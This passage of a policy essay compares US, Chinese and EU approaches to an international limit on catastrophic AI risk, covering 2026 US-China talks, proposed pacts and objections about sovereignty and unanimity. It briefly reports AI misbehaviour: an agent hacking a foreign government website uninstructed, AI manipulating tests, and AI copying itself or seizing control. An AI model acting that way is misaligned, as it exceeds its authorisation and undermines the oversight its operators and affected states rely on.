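China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' promise on thresholds. This is weak evidence that it opposes limits, because its official texts call for several measures that a limit would need. The government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for timely risk assessments, a widely recognised safety framework, different rules for different tiers of risk, a testing system, and the sharing of threat information between countries. The plan does not bind China to these measures, and it does not specify where the tiers should begin or how much risk is too much.

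The plan treats the UN as the main forum. CSIS thinks China sees UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and gain soft power. That is plausible, but a country can gain influence by proposing a good rule. A stronger reason to doubt the proposals is that China has not used the UN to propose a risk limit.

China is also building its own institution. Xi (2025), in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was opening new horizons for humanity, and at the same summit he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. ThePrint reports that it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Roytburg (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the organisation began in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. Pakistan,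 a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Members that share this worry might resist a risk limit that preserved the leading companies' advantage. If the organisation did agree on a limit, nearly all the frontier developers it covered would be Chinese, so China would in effect be limiting its own companies with other countries' endorsement.

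The Chinese government's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warned in the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and added a way of grading risks by how people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed. According to GCSP, the framework has a separate tier for advanced systems trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP. The framework is guidance and does not attach probabilities to its grades.

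China's binding rules are stricter but mostly address dangers other than catastrophic risk. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under the related technical standard, a model passes only if it refuses at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. Many of these questions concern political subversion, discrimination and other banned content. China therefore has the legal means to keep a model off its market and some experience of setting pass marks. It could use these to limit catastrophic risk, but it has not published a limit for that risk.

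Chinese developers have not publicly filled this gap. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' 2025 policies and found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. By contrast, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have written a framework that calls for tests of extreme risks before release, GCSP notes.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China agreed on more in private talks than their UN speeches suggest. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol for keeping the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP. On 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York, where their teams discussed a channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI,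 although their officials had held one in Geneva in May 2024.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Afterwards both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a second exchange in November (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that China, in its account, referred to jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI.

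Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would make a common limit easier to apply. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed a week later that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

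The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It says Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The military agreement is much less firmly established than the incident channel until both governments publish the same wording.

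Even the channel is only a promise to talk, but it has a good precedent. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and eight months later they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles. However, they had been negotiating those limits since 1969, whereas the American and Chinese governments have not announced any negotiations on limiting AI.

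Their rivalry makes such negotiations difficult. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries' data centres. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

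### The European Union

The EU has the most developed law of the three. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include major threats to public health and safety. The Act does not specify how much of this risk may remain. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign it must define, for each of the main dangers, "appropriate systemic risk tiers" that "are measurable".

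The tiers must refer to a model's capabilities and may also use estimates of risk. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The company explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justifies that decision. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

The company therefore proposes the level, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, reviews it. Signatories must give the office their safety framework and a report on each model. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require safety measures and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers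 of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A measurable risk level can still be a poor one. The Future of Life Institute's comparison shows that developers set their limits in different ways in 2025. Anthropic used descriptions of dangerous capabilities and admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. xAI used test scores, requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The institute found that xAI had not connected either number to a specific way harm might occur.

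On biology and chemistry, xAI's limit is almost the same as the Chinese standard's, because refusing more than 95% of questions means answering fewer than 1 in 20. But the two tests cover different things, so a treaty that only required models to refuse 95% of dangerous questions could satisfy both and leave the actual level of risk almost entirely undefined.

The AI Office could create a common European level of tolerable risk without writing one down. Suppose it accepted one company's risk tier that allowed a model to raise a novice's chance of making a biological weapon by 5 percentage points, and later rejected another company's tier that allowed 20 points. Other developers would learn that the limit lay between the two. This process would be slow, and outsiders could follow it only if the office published its reasons. It would still be the closest any of the three powers has come to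 having a regulator decide how much catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable.

The Act applies to American and Chinese companies that put models on the EU market, so a European limit could affect development elsewhere. Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act. However, a developer could withhold a model from Europe, and one that used a model only for its own research abroad would probably fall outside the Act. The EU signed the Seoul promise on thresholds, but it has not proposed its own system to other states as the basis for a shared limit.

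### Where the three positions overlap

The table compares the three positions as of early December 2026.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared international limit | Rejects limits set by global bodies | Favours UN rules, has proposed no level | Signed the Seoul promise, has proposed no level |
| Who decides how much catastrophic risk is acceptable | Developers | Developers, with official guidance | Developers propose, the AI Office reviews |
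| Power to keep a model off the market | Only in proposed bills | Yes, used mainly for content | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Loss of control | Officials often dismiss the worst cases | A stated concern in official guidance | One of the risks signatories must assess |

The three positions overlap most on weapons. The EU's Code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the Chinese framework warns that AI could spread knowledge of them, and the American government wants to keep advanced models from terrorists. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested to the Security Council that countries start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Countries could probably agree on this quickly, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to make such weapons by any means. They would find it harder to agree on how much a model may help a terrorist before its developer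 has to withhold it.

The United States, China and the EU agree less about loss of control. Xi has said several times that AI must remain under human control, and the EU requires developers to assess this risk. Trump and his officials have mocked the most extreme warnings, though Bessent wants humans in command of military AI. All three could sign a statement about human control, but the American government might interpret it as a rule for military commanders, while the EU might apply it to developers.

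GCSP argues that the major powers are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. These closely match the four that signatories to the EU's Code must assess. GCSP also reports rough agreement on regulating models trained with about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, though the EU's threshold is one-tenth of the lower figure. This common ground is useful for deciding which models to examine and what to look for, but it doesn't cover how much risk governments should accept.

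### Wagman's pact on warning signs

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks the United States and China could restrain AI without trusting each other or sharing many values. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree only on preventing catastrophes that neither wants. They would choose warning signs in advance and slow or pause certain kinds of development if those signs appeared. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in computing power. Wagman considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit.

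For the United States and China, the cost of pausing frontier AI development depends on whether the other country pauses too. Suppose a three-month pause would cost the United States $200 billion, including $150 billion from losing its lead over China, and a catastrophe would cost it $20 trillion. If the United States paused alone, the pause would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 percentage point. If China paused as well, the cost would fall to $50 billion, and a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. A pact could therefore make both countries willing to pause at a lower level of risk than either would if acting alone.

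Each would have to believe that the other had stopped. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants detection to be likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that compliance makes sense. Some signs would be easier to check than others. Outsiders can look for the chips and electricity needed for a large increase in computing power, but only someone inside a company can measure how much of its research is done by AI.

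Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering whose members include the United States, China and the European Commission. Members agree on a list of measures, review one another's compliance and publicly name countries with serious weaknesses, whose banks may then find foreign business harder and more expensive. They have never set a tolerable amount of money laundering. Countries can cooperate in this way without agreeing on a tolerable level of risk. But money laundering remains widespread, and governments can live with that much more easily than with repeated failures to control advanced AI.

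Whether Wagman's pact needs a common level of tolerable risk depends on which part of it states adopt. To warn each other about incidents, they would only need a clear rule, such as a requirement to report within 72 hours when an AI system breaks into a computer in another country. They could also agree to pause at a fixed warning sign, such as AI leading half of a developer's research, while disagreeing about the probability of disaster at that point.

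If the rule depends on safeguards, it is difficult to decide when to pause and resume development. Wagman wants development to slow when a dangerous capability approaches "faster than safeguards can keep up". States could interpret this as keeping risk no higher than it is today. Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions a year and its monitoring stops 99% of them, so that 10 succeed. If newer agents attempted 10,000 equally harmful actions, the monitoring would have to stop 99.9% of them to keep the number that succeed at 10. Inspectors could apply this rule without knowing how likely any of those actions was to cause a catastrophe.

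But a rule of this kind makes today's risk the tolerable level, whatever that risk is. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk is even roughly right, safeguards that only kept up would leave it far above Stuart Russell's proposed ceiling.

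## Objections from sovereignty and the lowest common denominator

A common limit would face two political objections even if states could measure a model's risk perfectly. Many people think each country should decide for itself how much AI risk to run. Others expect an agreement that needs every government's consent to set the limit at whatever level the least willing government accepts, so states would give up some freedom and gain little safety.

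### Risk as a choice for each electorate

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that international control of advanced AI must take account of every country's sovereignty. If AI will change how a country's schools, hospitals and army work, its voters have a strong claim to decide how much risk to accept in return.

Two countries that agree about the size of a risk could reasonably disagree about whether to tolerate it, because their needs differ. Suppose a model carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a pandemic that kills a tenth of the people in every country. For a country of 50 million, that is 500 expected deaths a year. If the country has few doctors and the model would save 20,000 of its people a year by diagnosing their illnesses, the model looks well worth having. In a rich country of the same size, the model might save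 only 200 people a year, and voters could sensibly refuse it.

The main reply is that a risk borne by everyone is not an internal matter. Across 8 billion people, the same model would cause 80,000 expected deaths a year, four times the number of lives it would save in the country that wanted it. Nearly all of the people at risk live elsewhere and had no vote. The rich country also could not protect itself by banning the model at home. *International Governance*, from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), makes this point, noting that no country has a monopoly on AI development. The reply is convincing for pandemics and loss of control, but much less so for harms that stay mostly within one country, such as unemployment.

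AI without limits can also violate sovereignty. Tsvetelina van Benthem, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), lists recent incidents, including one in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without being instructed to. She asks what would follow if a state's defensive AI attacked another state without its operators' knowledge. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the possibility that a leading AI power would deliberately violate other countries' sovereignty. A government that wants to protect its independence therefore has some reason to want limits on everyone's AI.

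### Decisions by bodies that voters cannot remove

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organisations are unlikely ever to be democratic, because citizens have so little control over decisions made that far away. Voters who think a risk limit is wrong can remove their own government but not a treaty council. The risk analyst Chauncey Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should only quantify risks, and that letting them make the decision was a sign of autocracy. By this standard, letting a scientific commission choose the world's limit would be worse than letting governments negotiate it.

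Defenders of a treaty can reply that joining one is an exercise of sovereignty, as an international court said in 1923 in a case about Germany's control of the Kiel Canal. National parliaments could also approve the risk limit, leaving the international body only to check compliance. But a limit that needs every parliament's approval is hard to update, and frontier AI changes quickly. As a compromise, parliaments could approve a range, such as 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, and let the international body move the limit within it.

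*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty admitted international inspectors because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. It assumes that states with a similar belief about AI would also give less weight to sovereignty. If so, many sovereignty objections are partly disagreements about how large the risk is, which better treaty drafting won't resolve.

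A shared maximum also restricts states less than a uniform standard would, because each state can still set a stricter limit, as Denmark does for arsenic in drinking water. This freedom is less useful for AI, because a stricter country would still be exposed to other countries' models. It also wouldn't help a country that wanted a looser limit.

### Military programmes and poorer countries

In 1998, after India's nuclear tests, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the existing nuclear order "nuclear apartheid". The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and required every other member to do without. A limit on AI risk could be just as unequal, especially if it exempted armies. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI does not cover national defence. If a risk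 limit had a similar exemption, a government could continue a dangerous project by moving it from a company to its defence ministry.

Enforcement could be unequal too. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), controls built into chips, such as remote disablement, would concentrate power in a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States at present. A country that bought its chips abroad might lose the use of its data centres over an unrelated dispute.

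Consent does not fully answer this objection, because a weak state may sign an unfair treaty when the alternative is worse. But the objection is to unequal terms, and states could write fairer ones. The 2023 draft for a compute cap, for instance, prohibits both military and civilian systems above its limit. The great powers would resist such terms, but without a treaty the weaker states would still bear the risk and have no say.

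Poorer countries also have little influence over the standards that might apply to them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes the "Compute South", which is less well placed to shape AI development, from the "Compute Desert", which has few prospects of influencing AI through control over computing power. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, complains that a small group of countries and firms dominates the bodies that set standards. The complaint is fair, although China has an interest in making it.

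Few poorer countries have frontier developers, so a limit would harm them mainly by delaying or restricting their access to useful models. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) proposes a three-layer system meant to reconcile national control of AI with control of extreme risks. It cites the international rules for systemically important banks, which require about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world economy to hold extra capital. If a risk limit similarly covered only the few most dangerous models, states would keep control of most of their AI policy.

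### What international law already asks of states

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development of their models on 12 September 2026. Koh, a former chief lawyer of the US State Department, and Walton responded four days later with their appeal for urgent legal efforts.

Lawyers would have a precedent to build on. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms across the American border. It ruled that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury to another. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, says that states where companies develop AI agents "arguably" have a similar duty under international law to take care to prevent or reduce harm to people and governments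 abroad, whether a malfunction or misuse causes it.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. If they are right, a government cannot treat the extinction risk its developers create as a purely domestic matter, even before it signs a treaty. But lawyers still dispute the precautionary principle's legal status. In 1998, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether it had become a general principle of international law.

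Existing law also deals much better with past harm than with future harm. The smelter tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury, which nobody can produce for a catastrophe that has not occurred. *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that no central authority enforces the rules. Compensation would be impossible after an extinction, and Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds the law on compensation for cross-border AI harm underdeveloped.

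These duties also do not set a numerical limit on risk. A duty of care requires reasonable effort, so a government that inspected its developers thoroughly might satisfy it while they ran a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk. Under the duty that Druzin and colleagues propose, any extinction risk above zero calls for action, but governments would still have to decide when they had done enough. States could settle this with a treaty that sets the level of risk at which reasonable care requires a developer to stop.

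### How the least willing state sets the level

In a 1980 book on fisheries agreements, the political scientist Arild Underdal described a "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that when every party must agree, they can adopt only what the least enthusiastic one will accept.

Suppose three states with frontier developers want different limits on the yearly chance that a state's developers cause a catastrophe. The cautious state wants 1 in 100 million, the moderate state 1 in a million and the permissive state 1 in 1,000. Each already applies its own limit at home, and its developers use the full allowance. If the agreement must be unanimous, the permissive state can veto anything stricter than 1 in 1,000. The other two can accept that limit, but it would not require any state to change anything, and the permissive state's developers would still create 99.9% of the total risk.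 The agreement could even triple the total risk if companies in the other two states persuaded their governments to allow them the full 1 in 1,000 as well.

The three states could instead agree on vague wording, such as a promise to prevent "unacceptable" risk. Each could then interpret "unacceptable" by its own number, although the strictest and laxest numbers differ by a factor of 100,000. Summit declarations so far have been about this vague. The vagueness may be partly because governments had no agreed way to estimate the risk, so it is not clear evidence that a permissive state blocked a number.

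Companies can also settle for the lowest standard they are allowed to meet. After xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the company did only the minimum each country required, according to Just Security.

The example assumes that each government's preferred limit is fixed. But the permissive state may allow 1 in 1,000 only because it fears falling behind, and it might accept a much stricter limit if its rivals did too. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This is good reason to hope that governments' preferences are closer than their public positions. However, a government can oppose extinction and still think that its own developers are the safest ones to take the lead.

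### Arms races and weaker thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argued in 2025 that this kind of reasoning weakens safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they say that AI companies and safety organisations use competition with China and speculative existential risks to justify putting AI into military and other critical systems before it meets established standards.

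Under those standards, engineers decide how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. The strictest of four levels allows at most one failure in 10,000, and the weakest allows one in ten. xAI's 2025 limit of 1 in 20 for answering restricted questions would guarantee only the weakest level, though the comparison is rough because test questions differ from attacks.

Khlaaf and West point out that an earlier arms race did not lower nuclear safety standards. Starr helped develop the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, yet he later recommended that nuclear power expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. Khlaaf and West also think lower standards would weaken the United States, because adversaries could exploit unreliable AI in its military.

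Their evidence is mostly about American institutions, though they also cite Israel's use of AI to select targets. They did not study bargaining between governments, but the same pressure probably applies there. President Trump's condition for accepting guardrails, for example, is that the United States must not fall far behind China. If each government sets its limit by what it expects its rival to do, and expects the worst, both limits will be loose.

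The nuclear precedent is less reassuring for competition between states. Starr's recommendation was for power stations, which either side could have built more slowly without losing the Cold War. Both sides took much greater risks with public safety when making plutonium for bombs, where competition was fiercest. In 1949 the American plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding area in a secret experiment. The Soviet plant at Mayak dumped waste into a river that villagers drank from. Governments could hold power stations to a higher standard than bomb factories, but the same AI model may serve both hospitals and armies.

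Fear of extinction does not always lead people to ask for weaker limits, though. Miotti uses it to argue for a ban, and the companies that called in September for slower development were asking for a less intense race. Khlaaf and West's criticism applies best to people who think the danger is a reason for their own country to develop the technology first.

Khlaaf and West want global bodies in which civil society, legislatures and judges help decide how much risk is tolerable. This would partly address Dahl's worry about democratic control, but permissive states would still have a veto.

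### A small club, a schedule and trade conditions

States have several ways to get below the laxest number. The table applies them to the three states in the example.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk from all three states |
|---|---|
| No agreement | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Unanimous limit of 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 333 if all three use the full allowance |
| Club of the cautious and moderate states at 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
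| Limit that tightens from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million over six years | About 1 in 1,000 at first, 1 in 500,000 from the seventh year |
| Trade conditions that bring the permissive state to 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 |

A small club of states has fewer vetoes. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, doubts that a single UN agency for AI could manage its members' competing priorities and values. If one UN member with no frontier developers refused any limit stricter than 1 in 100, the others could leave it out and lose almost nothing. But a club without the permissive state would reduce the total risk by only about 0.1%.

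The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects some AI institutions to be universal and others to be narrower groups of like-minded countries. For a risk limit, including the countries where the dangerous developers are based matters more than having members that think alike. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, wants the EU to lead a new body because of its regulatory experience and credibility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The EU might write better rules than that coalition, but they would reduce most of the risk only if the EU brought both countries in.

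Phasing in a strict limit could make it easier for the permissive state to accept, since its companies would have time to adapt and its rivals would face the same limit. Suppose the maximum annual risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and becomes ten times stricter every two years until it reaches 1 in a million. Over ten years, the permissive state's developers would create a total risk of about 1 in 450, compared with 1 in 100 if the limit never changed. About 90% of that risk would fall in the first two years. Tightening the limit every year instead would halve the total, so a loose starting point is worth conceding only if the next step comes soon.

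The Montreal Protocol worked somewhat like this. In 1987 its parties agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s, and within five years the richer countries had agreed to stop producing them by 1996. Chemical companies had found substitutes by then, whereas AI developers may not find a safe way to build the systems they want. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, recommends a similar structure for China's new AI organisation, a framework convention followed by protocols, so that duties can grow as consensus permits. But if every step needs a new consensus, the permissive state can stop after the first one. It would be better if each step took effect automatically unless all parties agreed to cancel it. The cautious state's veto would then protect the stricter limit, though the permissive state could still withdraw.

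Trade conditions make it expensive to refuse the limit. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that didn't join, and the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that a club of countries with strong climate policies put tariffs on imports from everyone else. Suppose staying below 1 in a million would cost the permissive state's developers $30 billion a year, and they earn $50 billion a year in profit from the other two markets. If those markets admit only developers that meet the limit, complying leaves them $20 billion a year better off than losing the sales. If they earn only $20 billion a year there, they will probably give up the sales.

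The condition would have to cover models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells. It would also bring back part of the sovereignty objection, because a poor country that signs to avoid losing access to AI has not consented very freely. A large country could respond with tariffs of its own. Trade conditions would probably work best on a government that mainly wants its companies to make money, and worst on one that thinks its survival depends on leading in AI.
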